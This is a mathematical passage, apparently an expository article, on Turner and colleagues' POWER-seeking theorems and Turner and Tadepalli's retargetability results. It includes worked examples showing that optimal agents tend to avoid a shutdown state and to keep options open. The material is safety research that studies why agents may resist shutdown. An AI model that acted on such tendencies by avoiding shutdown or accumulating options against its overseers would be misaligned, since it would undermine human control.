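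They prove that both limits exist and that POWER is in fact Lipschitz continuous in $\gamma$ on the interval from 0 to 1, so changing the discount rate by $\delta$ changes POWER by at most a fixed multiple of $\delta$. Each entry of a visit distribution is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. It can become unbounded only at $\gamma=1$, where it grows no faster than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by $1-\gamma$ leaves a function with bounded slope. Because there are finitely many policies and the rewards are bounded, one bound on the slope holds for all of them.

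### POWER in the example environment

Suppose the reward of each state in figure 1 is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At the terminal state $\varnothing$ the agent has no choice, so POWER is the mean of one draw, 1/2. At $r_{\searrow}$ the agent can settle in either inner state, so POWER is the expected maximum of two draws, 2/3.

Let $y$ be the reward at $\ell_{\swarrow}$ and $x$ the reward at $\ell_{\nwarrow}$. Starting from $\ell_{\swarrow}$, staying yields $y$. Alternating between the two states yields $(x+\gamma y)/(1+\gamma)$, since the agent is at $\ell_{\nwarrow}$ on the next step and back at $\ell_{\swarrow}$ on the one after. The larger of the two values is $(\max(x,y)+\gamma y)/(1+\gamma)$, which has the expected value shown in the table.

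| State | POWER | $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varnothing$ | $\frac12$ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| $\ell_{\nwarrow}$ | $\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac12+\frac23\gamma\right)$ | 0.500 | 0.579 | 0.583 |
| $\ell_{\swarrow}$ | $\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac23+\frac12\gamma\right)$ | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| $r_{\searrow}$ | $\frac23$ | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

At $\gamma=0$ only the next step matters, and the agent can reach the better of two states from either $\ell_{\swarrow}$ or $r_{\searrow}$. The left-hand room is at a disadvantage only when later steps also matter.

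The POWER values of the two left-hand states converge as $\gamma$ grows. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, then their POWER differs by at most $(c-b)(1-\gamma)$. So a step that a farsighted agent can immediately reverse hardly changes its POWER.

### What the number depends on

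Each value in the table is calculated for one distribution over reward functions. If the distribution contains only the reward function that gives 1 at $\varnothing$ and 0 elsewhere, the terminal state has POWER 1 and $r_{\searrow}$ has POWER 0. With a single reward function, POWER measures only the agent's prospects for that one goal (with the current reward removed). Comparing POWER across orbits is meant to restore the generality that a result for one distribution lacks.

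The definition of POWER also assumes that the agent can find the optimal policy, however obscure. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have the reader buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. In an appendix, they describe an environment with $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. One state leads to two terminal states, each through half of the actions. Another leads to three, but only one action leads to the first and one to the second, while all the rest lead to the third. The second state usually has more POWER, by proposition 6.6. An agent that learns by trial and error would almost never discover the two rare actions, so in practice it would have only one outcome there. Turner and colleagues therefore define a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the policy the agent would actually produce for each reward function. The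 propositions discussed here use the original definition.

For actions, the definition takes the expected POWER of the next state. Action $a$ "seeks more POWER" than $a'$ at state $s$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_a\sim T(s,a)}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_a,\gamma)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{s_{a'}\sim T(s,a')}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_{a'},\gamma)\right],$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the distribution of the next state. The inequality is weak, so two actions with equal expected POWER each "seek more POWER" than the other, and every action seeks more POWER than itself. In ordinary English "more" excludes equality.

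### Optimality probability

The optimality probability of action $a$ at state $s$ is the probability, for $R$ drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, that at least one optimal policy takes $a$ at $s$. Ties count for every action involved, so these probabilities can add up to more than 1. For example, if all states have the same reward, each action has optimality probability 1. This definition needs no bound on the rewards, because a probability always exists.

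The values at $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=1$ are again limits. For a fixed reward function, the set of optimal policies changes only finitely many times as $\gamma$ runs from 0 to 1, so it stops changing as $\gamma$ gets close to either endpoint. The optimality probability at $\gamma=1$ is defined using the set of policies that are optimal for all $\gamma$ close enough to 1. This criterion is finer than long-run average reward, because rewards collected before the long-run behavior begins can still break ties between policies with the same average.

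With independent uniform rewards, the three actions at $\star$ compare as follows.

| Action at $\star$ | POWER of next state, $\gamma=0$ | POWER of next state, $\gamma=1$ | Probability optimal, $\gamma=0$ | Probability optimal, $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2/3 | 7/12 | 1/3 | 0.29 |
| Right | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.47 |
| Shut down | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.24 |

At $\gamma=0$, the agent moves to whichever of the three neighbouring states has the highest reward, so each action is equally likely to be optimal even though shutting down has less POWER. At $\gamma=1$, right is the action most likely to be optimal, but its probability of being optimal is less than one half.

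### Copies and non-dominated options

Both propositions rest on a precise version of the idea that one place offers everything another does. A set of options $X$ *contains a copy* of a set $X'$ if some involution $\phi$ of the states, a permutation that swaps some pairs of states and leaves the others alone, turns every vector in $X'$ into a vector in $X$. Since visit distributions are functions of the discount rate $\gamma$, the same $\phi$ has to work at every $\gamma$.

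The last requirement makes the condition demanding. A visit distribution is a power series in $\gamma$, where the coefficient of $\gamma^t$ gives the probability of being in each state at time $t$. Two such series that agree at every discount rate have the same coefficients. Each behaviour in $X'$ must therefore have a counterpart in $X$ that visits the corresponding states at the same times with the same probabilities. The agent is at its starting state at time 0, so $\phi$ must send the starting state of $X'$ to that of $X$.

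An option is *non-dominated* if it is the unique best one for some reward function at some discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues write $\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{nd}}(s)$ for the non-dominated options at $s$. The discount rate turns out not to matter. Given a reward function $R$ and rates $\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$, they define

$$R'(s) = V^*_R(s,\gamma) - \gamma^*\max_a \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}\left[V^*_R(s',\gamma)\right].$$

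The optimal values for $R$ at $\gamma$ then satisfy the Bellman optimality equation for $R'$ at $\gamma^*$, so $R'$ has the same optimal policies at $\gamma^*$ as $R$ has at $\gamma$. So if an option is uniquely best at one discount rate, it is also uniquely best at any other rate under a suitably adjusted reward function.

The non-dominated options at a given discount rate are the corners of the options' convex hull. A product $\mathbf{f}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$ always reaches its maximum at a corner, so deleting dominated options never lowers the optimal value. Of the six options that begin with going right from $\star$, only two are corners: going straight to $r_{\nearrow}$ and staying, or going straight to $r_{\searrow}$ and staying.

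### Proposition 6.6: states with more options

The proposition requires only that $\mathcal{F}(s)$ contain a copy of $\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{nd}}(s')$. Then, at each $\gamma$ from 0 to 1, $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ for most bounded distributions, in the sense of the "most" relation. If some non-dominated option at $s$ also lies outside that copy, the reverse comparison fails for every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1.

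Take $s'=\ell_{\swarrow}$ and $s=r_{\searrow}$, and let $\phi$ be the earlier swap of the two rooms' inner states. This swap turns both options at $\ell_{\swarrow}$ into options at $r_{\searrow}$, so the hypothesis holds. The third option at $r_{\searrow}$, moving to $r_{\nearrow}$ and staying there, is non-dominated and lies outside the copy, so the extra condition holds too. For $s'=\varnothing$, a swap of $\varnothing$ with either $\ell_{\swarrow}$ or $r_{\searrow}$ works, because the only option at $\varnothing$ is to stay.

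The proof begins with a comparison for one reward vector at a time. Permuting options and rewards together leaves their product unchanged, so the best value available in $\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{nd}}(s')$ under $\mathbf{r}$ equals the best value in its copy under $\mathbf{P}_\phi\mathbf{r}$. The copy lies inside $\mathcal{F}(s)$, where the agent can do at least as well. Since $\phi$ sends $s'$ to $s$, removing the reward of the starting state does not disturb the comparison. Averaging over rewards gives, for every bounded distribution $\mathcal{D}$,

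$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma) \;\leq\; \text{POWER}_{\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma).$$

Now suppose that $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution under which $s'$ has strictly more POWER than $s$. Because $\phi$ is an involution, applying it to $\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}$ gives $\mathcal{D}$ back. Using the inequality twice, first for $\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}$ and then for $\mathcal{D}$, one finds

$$\text{POWER}_{\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}}(s') \;\leq\; \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s) \;<\; \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s') \;\leq\; \text{POWER}_{\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}}(s).$$

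Every distribution that favours $s'$ therefore has a partner that favours $s$, and the counting lemma finishes the proof. Lemma E.24 in the appendix proves this in a slightly more general form, with any increasing function of optimal value in place of the value itself, so the result does not depend on measuring power by the plain average.

For the second part, we can choose a continuous, bounded reward distribution with IID rewards, so that its orbit has a single element. The leftover option at $s$ is uniquely best for some reward vector and for all vectors close to it. Rescaling the rewards by a positive factor, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change which visit distribution is best, because all visit distributions have the same total at a given $\gamma$. We can therefore move the vector into a region that the reward distribution covers. The leftover option then raises the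 optimal value with positive probability, so the POWER of $s$ is strictly greater.

### Proposition 6.9: actions that keep options open

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions at the same state. Let $F_a$ be the set of options at $s$ for policies that take $a$ there, and let $F_{a'}$ be the corresponding set for $a'$. The proposition's two conclusions both assume that $F_a$ contains a copy of $F_{a'}$, and each has a further condition of its own. The copy must include dominated options, although a more general lemma in the appendix needs only the non-dominated ones for the conclusion about optimality.

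1. *POWER.* If the agent cannot return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then $a$ leads to at least as much expected POWER as $a'$ for most bounded distributions.
2. *Optimality.* If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond $a$ and $a'$ only by taking one of these actions at $s$ (or an equivalent action with the same transition probabilities), then $a$ is at least as likely to be optimal as $a'$ for most distributions of any kind.

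Both hold at every $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. If $F_a$ also has an option outside the copy that is non-dominated among all the options at $s$, neither converse holds for $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1.

In figure 1, take $s=\star$, with right as $a$ and left as $a'$. The relabelling must now swap the room entrances $\ell_{\triangleleft}$ and $r_{\triangleright}$ as well as the inner states, and it leaves $\star$ and $\varnothing$ in place. The left has four options, because the agent can go to either inner state first and, once at $\ell_{\swarrow}$, can either stay or alternate. Their images are four of the six options on the right. The agent cannot return to $\star$ from the left-hand room, so the condition for POWER holds. It can enter either room only by going left or right at $\star$, so the condition for optimality holds. The two remaining options on the right both end with staying at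 $r_{\nearrow}$. The one that first spends a step at $r_{\searrow}$ is dominated, but the direct one is not, which rules out both converses.

The first condition lets the proof reuse the argument for states. A policy in $F_{a'}$ takes $a'$ whenever it is at $s$. If the agent could return to $s$, this requirement would limit its later choices, but POWER at the next state is defined without that limit. If the agent cannot return, deleting the first step from $F_{a'}$ leaves exactly the options available after $a'$.

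The second condition concerns the actions at $s$ other than $a$ and $a'$, because an optimal action must do at least as well as every action available there. The proof, in lemma E.28, shows that whenever $a'$ is optimal for $R$, $a$ is optimal for $\phi\cdot R$. Swapping the rewards gives each option's copy in $F_a$ the value that the option had in $F_{a'}$, and the extra options in $F_a$ cannot lower the value of $a$. The other actions must also keep their old values, which they do if they never lead to a state whose reward has moved. The probability that $a'$ is optimal under $\mathcal{D}$ is then at most the probability that $a$ is optimal under $\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}$, and the same chain of inequalities follows.

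A small environment shows what can go wrong without this condition. From $s$, the agent can go to a terminal state $x$, to a terminal state $y$, or to a corridor $w$ that leads only to $y$. Swapping $x$ and $y$ turns the single option that starts by moving to $x$ into the one that starts by moving directly to $y$. The agent cannot return from $x$ to $s$, so the POWER conclusion holds. But the agent can also reach $y$ through the corridor. With the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 assigned to the four states and $\gamma=0.9$, going to $x$ is optimal for 12 of the 24 arrangements, going directly to $y$ for 8, and taking the corridor for 4. Without the corridor, going directly to $y$ would be optimal in those 4 arrangements too.

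Turner and colleagues suggest a more lifelike application, in which an agent moving through a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately because doing so reduces the agent's options. The natural relabelling swaps each state in which the vase is intact with the otherwise identical state in which it is broken. If the agent can later return to its present position with the vase broken, this relabelling sends that later state to the current state $s$. But both option sets start at $s$, so $\phi$ must leave $s$ in place, and the natural relabelling fails. The formal result therefore applies only to versions of the room that exclude such a return or have some other suitable symmetry.

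The two conclusions also concern separate counts of reward functions. Suppose that in figure 1 the reward is 1 at the right-hand entrance $r_{\triangleright}$, 0.01 at $\ell_{\swarrow}$ and 0 elsewhere, and that $\gamma=0.5$. Going right is the only optimal action, because it collects the large reward once. But no reward remains on the right after that step, so going left leads to more POWER (0.01 against 0). Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), summarizes the theory as showing that most reward functions "have an optimal policy which seeks power". If "seeks power" means taking the action that keeps more options open, the second conclusion supports this summary in the environments it covers. If it means seeking more POWER, the summary requires a count of the reward functions for which both conclusions hold, which proposition 6.9 does not provide.

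### When seeking POWER is a detour

POWER is defined using optimal value, but this does not guarantee that an optimal agent seeks POWER. An appendix to the 2021 paper gives a counterexample in which, from $s_1$, action N leads to $s_2$ and action NE leads to $s_3$. With independent uniform rewards and $\gamma=1$, Turner and colleagues report POWER 3/4 at $s_2$ and 2/3 at $s_3$, but N is optimal with probability 1/3 and NE with probability 2/3.

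Four states are enough to reproduce these numbers. From $s_2$ the agent can stay or move to $s_3$, from $s_3$ it can stay or move to $s_4$, and $s_4$ is terminal. An agent at $s_2$ can settle in any of three states, and one at $s_3$ in either of two, so at $\gamma=1$ the POWER of $s_2$ is the expected maximum of three reward draws and that of $s_3$ is the expected maximum of two. If $s_2$ has the highest reward of the three, the agent should go there and stay. In the other two-thirds of cases it should settle at $s_3$ or $s_4$. Going through $s_2$ would delay the higher reward by a step, so for $\gamma$ close enough to 1 going directly to $s_3$ is strictly better.

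The same environment shows why the definition of a copy requires an involution. Relabelling $s_3$ as $s_2$, $s_4$ as $s_3$ and $s_2$ as $s_4$ turns both options that begin with NE into options that begin with N, without changing their timing. N and NE are also the only actions at $s_1$, so the condition for optimality holds. If proposition 6.9 allowed any permutation, it would imply that N is at least as likely to be optimal as NE for most distributions. That is false, since independent uniform rewards form a one-element orbit on which NE is twice as likely to be optimal. The definition excludes this relabelling because it is a cycle of three states, and no involution has the same effect.

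The appendix also proves the stronger result that an action can *tend* to seek more POWER without tending to be optimal. In the long run, an agent can do everything from $s_2$ that it can do from $s_3$, so N leads to at least as much POWER as NE at $\gamma=1$ under every bounded distribution. NE is more often optimal but leads to less POWER, so neither property implies the other.

Turner and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that POWER depends on mean optimal value, while optimality probability resembles a comparison of medians. This doesn't explain their example, because for every reward function the long-run value available from $s_2$ is at least as high as that from $s_3$, so $s_2$ would do no worse by the median either. NE is more often optimal because the two routes usually offer the same long-run value, and the shorter one is then better.

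An action can nevertheless have higher POWER, which is a mean, but lower optimality probability, which is a frequency. Suppose that each state independently has reward 1 with probability 0.1 and reward 0 otherwise. One action leads to a state from which the agent can choose between two terminal states. Another leads to a state from which chance sends it to one of ten other terminal states. The first has POWER 0.19 and the second 0.1. At $\gamma=0.99$, the first action is strictly better only about 22 per cent of the time, mainly when at least one of its two terminal states has reward 1. The second is strictly better about 55 per cent of the time, mainly when both of those states have reward 0 and at least one of the ten has reward 1. (If all the terminal states have reward 0, the rewards of the two intermediate states decide, or the actions tie.) The first action has higher POWER because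 it is occasionally better by a large margin, and the size of the margin doesn't affect optimality probability.

### How often the conditions hold

Turner and colleagues write that propositions 6.6 and 6.9 "can only be applied given hard-to-satisfy environmental symmetries". Inserting a single corridor state between $\star$ and the right-hand room in figure 1 is enough to break the symmetry. An agent that goes left can then settle at time 2, while an agent that goes right has only reached the entrance by then and cannot stay there. No relabelling removes this difference in timing, so proposition 6.9 no longer applies. The right-hand room is unchanged, however, and with uniform rewards and $\gamma=1$, going right still leads to POWER 2/3, compared with 7/12 on the left.

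Random transitions create a similar problem. If the step from the entrance to an inner state succeeds with probability 0.9 on the left and 0.95 on the right, the visit distributions contain different numbers. A permutation only reorders the entries of a vector, so it cannot turn 0.9 into 0.95, even though the higher probability gives the right-hand room another advantage.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the tendency may still hold where they fail. It then has to be established in another way, for instance by direct calculation. For their shutdown result, Turner and colleagues instead compare only the long-run share of time that the agent spends in each state, which makes an extra corridor irrelevant.

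## Retargetable decision-makers

The proofs of propositions 6.6 and 6.9 rely on optimality mainly because an optimal agent's choice follows the rewards when they are swapped between outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli assumed this behaviour directly and dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. They write $f(X\mid\theta)$ for the value of the decision function at a set of outcomes $X$ and a parameter $\theta$. In the simplified Pac-Man game, $A$ contains only death, $B$ contains the cherry and the apple, and $\theta$ lists the three utilities. A parameter *favours* $A$ if $f(A\mid\theta) > f(B\mid\theta)$, and favours $B$ if $f(A\mid\theta) < f(B\mid\theta)$.

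### One permutation or several

Definition 3.3 concerns a set $\Theta$ of parameters that is closed under permutation, so that every rearrangement of an admissible parameter is also admissible. A function $f$ is *simply retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if there is a permutation $\phi$ such that, for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$,

$$f(A\mid\theta) > f(B\mid\theta) \;\Longrightarrow\; f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta) < f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

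This is the hypothesis of the counting lemma, with the same permutation for every orbit. So in every orbit, at least as many parameters favour $B$ as favour $A$.

Definition 3.5 allows several permutations, and $\Theta$ no longer has to be closed. For a given $\theta$, let $L$ be the set of parameters that lie in its orbit, belong to $\Theta$ and favour $A$. The function is *n-fold retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if for each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ there are permutations $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ with the following properties:

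1. For every $\theta^A$ in $L$ and every $i$, the parameter $\phi_i\cdot\theta^A$ favours $B$.
2. Each of these parameters $\phi_i\cdot\theta^A$ belongs to $\Theta$.
3. For $i\neq j$ and any $\theta^A$ and $\theta'$ in $L$, the parameters $\phi_i\cdot\theta^A$ and $\phi_j\cdot\theta'$ are different.

Definition 3.5 orders its quantifiers differently from definition 3.3. Simple retargetability requires one permutation that works for every parameter in $\Theta$. In definition 3.5, the permutations come after "for each $\theta$", so they may change from one orbit to the next, but they must still work for all of $L$ within an orbit.

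One-fold retargetability is therefore weaker than simple retargetability. Suppose that each parameter gives a reward of 1 or 2 to one of the three Pac-Man outcomes and 0 to the others. The agent chooses death whenever the reward is at death, and survival when the reward is 1 at the cherry or 2 at the apple. In the two remaining cases, it is equally likely to choose either. A retargeting permutation has to move a reward of 1 from death to the cherry and a reward of 2 from death to the apple. No single permutation does both, so the agent is not simply retargetable, but it is one-fold retargetable.

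In an example from Turner and Tadepalli, the parameter $\theta$ is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the agent chooses $A$ if $\theta=1$ and $B$ otherwise. The six numbers form one orbit. Swapping 1 with each of the other numbers gives five different parameters for which the agent chooses $B$, so the agent is five-fold retargetable.

### Theorem 3.6 and its bound

**Theorem 3.6.** If $f$ is $n$-fold retargetable from $A$ to $B$, then in every orbit at least $n$ times as many parameters in $\Theta$ favour $B$ as favour $A$.

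*Proof.* Choose any $\theta$ in $\Theta$. Define $L$ as above, and let $U$ be the set of parameters in the orbit of $\theta$ that belong to $\Theta$ and favour $B$. Take permutations $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ as in definition 3.5, and write $\phi_i\cdot L$ for the set obtained by applying $\phi_i$ to every element of $L$.

The elements of $\phi_i\cdot L$ are rearrangements of $\theta$. They favour $B$ by condition 1 and belong to $\Theta$ by condition 2, so $\phi_i\cdot L$ is a subset of $U$. Since $\phi_i$ has an inverse, it never sends two different parameters to the same one, and $\phi_i\cdot L$ has exactly as many elements as $L$. By condition 3, the sets $\phi_1\cdot L,\dots,\phi_n\cdot L$ have no elements in common. The orbit is finite, and therefore

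$$|U| \;\geq\; |\phi_1\cdot L\,\cup\dots\cup\,\phi_n\cdot L| \;=\; |\phi_1\cdot L|+\dots+|\phi_n\cdot L| \;=\; n\,|L|. \qquad ∎$$

The result also gives a lower bound on a share of each orbit. Let $t$ be the number of parameters in the orbit for which $f(A\mid\theta)=f(B\mid\theta)$. If $L$ is not empty, the share for which $B$ does at least as well as $A$ is

$$\frac{|U|+t}{|L|+|U|+t} \;=\; 1-\frac{|L|}{|L|+|U|+t} \;\geq\; 1-\frac{|L|}{|L|+n|L|} \;=\; \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

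If $L$ is empty, the share is 1. The bound counts ties as successes. For the Pac-Man satisficer with threshold 3, $n=2$ gives a bound of two-thirds. The true share is 1, although only a third of the orbit strictly favours survival.

A large $n$ partly compensates for an uneven prior. If no parameter is more than $K$ times as probable as another in its orbit, the probability of a parameter that favours $B$ is at least $n/K$ times the probability of one that favours $A$. The uneven Pac-Man prior from earlier had $K=45$, so $n=2$ guarantees a ratio of only 2 to 45, while $n=4{,}500$ would guarantee 100 to 1.

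The results are still not transitive, however large $n$ is. Take an orbit with parameters $\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{99}$ and functions $f_0,\dots,f_{99}$, where $f_i(\theta_j)$ is the remainder when $i+j$ is divided by 100. Then $f_1$ is greater than $f_0$ for 99 of the 100 parameters, $f_2$ is greater than $f_1$ for 99, and so on up to $f_{99}$, but $f_0$ is greater than $f_{99}$ for 99 of them.

Retargetability is sufficient for the "most" relation but not necessary. Consider an agent whose utilities for death, cherry and apple, in that order, are some arrangement of 10, 5 and 0. It chooses death for $(10,5,0)$ and $(10,0,5)$, survival for $(5,10,0)$ and $(0,5,10)$, and either with equal probability for the other two arrangements. Death and survival are each favored in two arrangements, so the relation holds with $n=1$. But the agent is not retargetable, because no single permutation turns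 both arrangements that favor death into ones that favor survival. Swapping the first two entries turns $(10,5,0)$ into $(5,10,0)$, but it turns $(10,0,5)$ into $(0,10,5)$, where the agent is undecided. Swapping the first and third turns $(10,5,0)$ into $(0,5,10)$, but it turns $(10,0,5)$ into $(5,0,10)$, where the agent is also undecided.

### Containing n copies

Checking definition 3.5 parameter by parameter is rarely practical. Turner and Tadepalli give a condition on the agent's options that implies the definition holds for a large class of decision rules. They describe each option as an *outcome lottery*, a list of its probabilities of leading to each of $d$ outcomes. If an option leads to one outcome for certain, its lottery has a 1 for that outcome and 0 for the others. If $\mathbf{u}$ lists the utilities of the outcomes, then $\mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{u}$ is the expected utility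 of the lottery $\mathbf{x}$.

A set $B$ *contains n copies* of $A$ if there are involutions $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ such that every set $B_i=\phi_i\cdot A$ lies inside $B$ and $\phi_i\cdot B_j=B_j$ whenever $i\neq j$. Each $\phi_i$ exchanges $A$ with $B_i$ and leaves the other copies in place, though it may rearrange the lotteries within them. In Pac-Man, swapping death with either the cherry or the apple leaves the other fruit in place, so the two fruits are two copies of death.

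Having more options does not guarantee that a set contains the best option under most arrangements of the utilities. Let $A$ contain only certain death, and let $B$ contain two lotteries, one with a 3/4 chance of the cherry and a 1/4 chance of the apple, the other with these chances reversed. No relabelling turns a certainty into a gamble, so $B$ contains no copy of $A$. If the three outcomes have utilities 10, 8 and 0 in some order, death is the best option when its utility is 10, and also when its utility is 8, because the better lottery is then worth only 7.5. Death is therefore best in four of the six arrangements, even though $B$ has twice as many options.

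The definition does not require the copies to be disjoint. Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote that every set therefore contains $n$ copies of itself for any $n$, since each $\phi_i$ can be the identity permutation. They accept this because requiring disjoint copies would exclude useful cases in which all the copies share an option that no permutation affects, such as the lottery that gives every outcome the same probability. Two copies can be identical only if both equal $A$. If $B_i=B_j$, then $\phi_i$ maps this set to itself because it is $B_j$ and to $A$ because it is $B_i$. In that case $B$ includes all of $A$, so the agent is never more likely to choose from $A$ than from $B$, and the $n$-fold relation holds trivially.

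The theorem counts only whole copies. If there are two ways to die and three fruits, the fruits contain one copy of the deaths, with one fruit left over, so the theorem gives $n=1$. But an agent that picks the best of five outcomes with different utilities survives in three-fifths of every orbit, a ratio of 3 to 2. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture, but do not prove, a fractional version of the result for optimal choice.

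### Why expected-utility choosers are retargetable

Let $C$ be the set of lotteries available to the agent, and let $p(X\mid\mathbf{u})$ be the probability that it chooses a lottery from $X$. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision function *EU-determined* if it depends only on the number of lotteries in $X$ and in $C$ and on their expected utilities. Such a function may depend on the expected utilities in any way, but not on the names of the outcomes.

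**Theorem A.13.** Suppose that $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$ through involutions $\phi_i$ that satisfy $\phi_i\cdot C=C$, and that $p$ is EU-determined. Then $p$ is $n$-fold retargetable from $A$ to $B$, and in every orbit of utility functions, at least $n$ times as many functions favour $B$ as favour $A$.

The proof uses two facts. Applying $\phi_i$ to both a lottery and the utilities leaves the expected utility unchanged. Since $\phi_i$ also maps $C$ to itself, an EU-determined chooser satisfies

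$$p(\phi_i\cdot X\mid\phi_i\cdot\mathbf{u}) = p(X\mid\mathbf{u}).$$

The other fact is that adding lotteries to $X$ cannot lower the probability of choosing from $X$.

*Proof that the permutations retarget.* Suppose that $\mathbf{u}$ favours $A$. As $\phi_i$ is its own inverse, it sends $A$ to $B_i$ and $B_i$ to $A$. Therefore

$$p(B\mid\phi_i\cdot\mathbf{u}) \geq p(B_i\mid\phi_i\cdot\mathbf{u}) = p(A\mid\mathbf{u}) > p(B\mid\mathbf{u}) \geq p(B_i\mid\mathbf{u}) = p(A\mid\phi_i\cdot\mathbf{u}),$$

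so $\phi_i\cdot\mathbf{u}$ favours $B$. It is also admissible, because every list of $d$ real numbers counts as a utility function here.

*Proof that the results cannot collide.* Suppose that $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{u}'$ both favour $A$ and that $\phi_i\cdot\mathbf{u}=\phi_j\cdot\mathbf{u}'$ for some $i\neq j$. Call this common utility function $\mathbf{v}$. Since $\phi_j$ sends $A$ to $B_j$, we have $p(B_j\mid\mathbf{v})=p(A\mid\mathbf{u}')$. But $\phi_i$ leaves $B_j$ in place, so $p(B_j\mid\mathbf{v})=p(B_j\mid\mathbf{u})$ as well. Together these give

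$$p(A\mid\mathbf{u}') = p(B_j\mid\mathbf{u}) \leq p(B\mid\mathbf{u}) < p(A\mid\mathbf{u}).$$

Exchanging the roles of $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{u}'$, and of $i$ and $j$, gives $p(A\mid\mathbf{u})<p(A\mid\mathbf{u}')$, a contradiction. All three conditions of definition 3.5 therefore hold, and theorem 3.6 supplies the count. ∎

Turner and Tadepalli themselves derive the result from a more general lemma, B.7.

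The condition $\phi_i\cdot C=C$ is necessary because options outside $A$ and $B$ can reduce how often the agent chooses from just one of them. Suppose the agent can choose certain death, a certain cherry, or a gamble with a 0.9 chance of the cherry and a 0.1 chance of the apple. Let $A$ be death and $B$ the certain cherry. Swapping death and cherry turns $A$ into $B$, but it turns the gamble into one that the agent does not have. Of the six ways to assign utilities 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple, death is best in three and the certain cherry in two. In the sixth, where the apple has utility 10, the cherry 5 and death 0, the gamble is worth 5.5 and beats the certain cherry.

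For optimal agents, this restriction can be avoided if all the disruptive options belong to $B$. In the figure 1 environment, an agent that maximizes its long-run reward per step can stay for ever in $\varnothing$, $\ell_{\swarrow}$, $r_{\searrow}$ or $r_{\nearrow}$, or alternate within either room. Swapping $\varnothing$ with $r_{\nearrow}$ would turn the alternation on the right into an impossible one between $r_{\searrow}$ and $\varnothing$. In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli first compare only the four places to stay, where the other three are copies of $\varnothing$. They then add the alternating options, which can only help the side that avoids $\varnothing$. So for at least three-quarters of every orbit, some policy that avoids shutdown maximizes long-run reward. The corresponding result in the 2021 paper guaranteed one half.

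### When retargeted parameters collide

The proof uses $\phi_i\cdot B_j=B_j$ to rule out collisions. Turner and Tadepalli show with an example that some such symmetry is needed. The parameters in the example are the six arrangements of 1, 2 and 3, with entries again listed in the order death, cherry, apple. The permutation $\phi_1$ swaps the numbers for death and the cherry, and $\phi_2$ swaps those for death and the apple.

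| Parameter that favours death | After $\phi_1$ | After $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 2) | (3, 1, 2) | (2, 3, 1) |
| (2, 1, 3) | (1, 2, 3) | (3, 1, 2) |
| (3, 2, 1) | (2, 3, 1) | (1, 2, 3) |

Every parameter in the last two columns favours survival, so both permutations retarget every parameter that favours death. But the six entries in these columns are only three distinct parameters, each appearing twice. Three parameters favour death and three favour survival, so the one-fold relation holds and the two-fold relation fails.

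The agent chooses death when sorting the numbers into increasing order takes an odd number of swaps, and survival when it takes an even number. Swapping any two numbers reverses the choice, so finding more swaps that retarget the agent does not show that more parameters favour survival.

The agent's behavior cannot depend only on expected utility. If the agent survives by picking one of the two fruits at random, it never chooses the apple under $(1,3,2)$ but chooses it half the time under $(3,1,2)$. An EU-determined chooser would have to give the apple the same probability in both cases, because the apple's utility is 2 in each and the three utilities on offer are the same.

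### Seven ways of choosing

Proposition A.11 applies the result to seven decision rules for finite sets of lotteries. Two are the versions of optimal choice already described, the optimality indicator and the random choice among the best lotteries. An anti-optimal agent picks the worst lottery. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each lottery with probability proportional to $e^{\mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{u}/T}$, where the temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is. A best-of-$k$ agent draws $k$ lotteries at random with replacement and takes the best. The satisficer is as before, with threshold $t$, and a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the lotteries.

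The table gives the probability of survival for the Pac-Man utilities 10, 5 and 0. Each of the three middle columns stands for two arrangements, because swapping the utilities of the two fruits does not change the probability. Turner and Tadepalli report the figures in the first four rows, and those in the last two follow from their definitions.

| Rule | Death has 10 | Death has 5 | Death has 0 | Favour survival : favour death |
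|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 : 2 |
| Anti-optimal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 : 2 |
| Boltzmann, $T=1$ | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 4 : 2 |
| Satisficing, $t=3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 : 0 |
| Best of $k=2$ | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 4 : 2 |
| Quantilizing, $q=1/2$ | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 4 : 2 |

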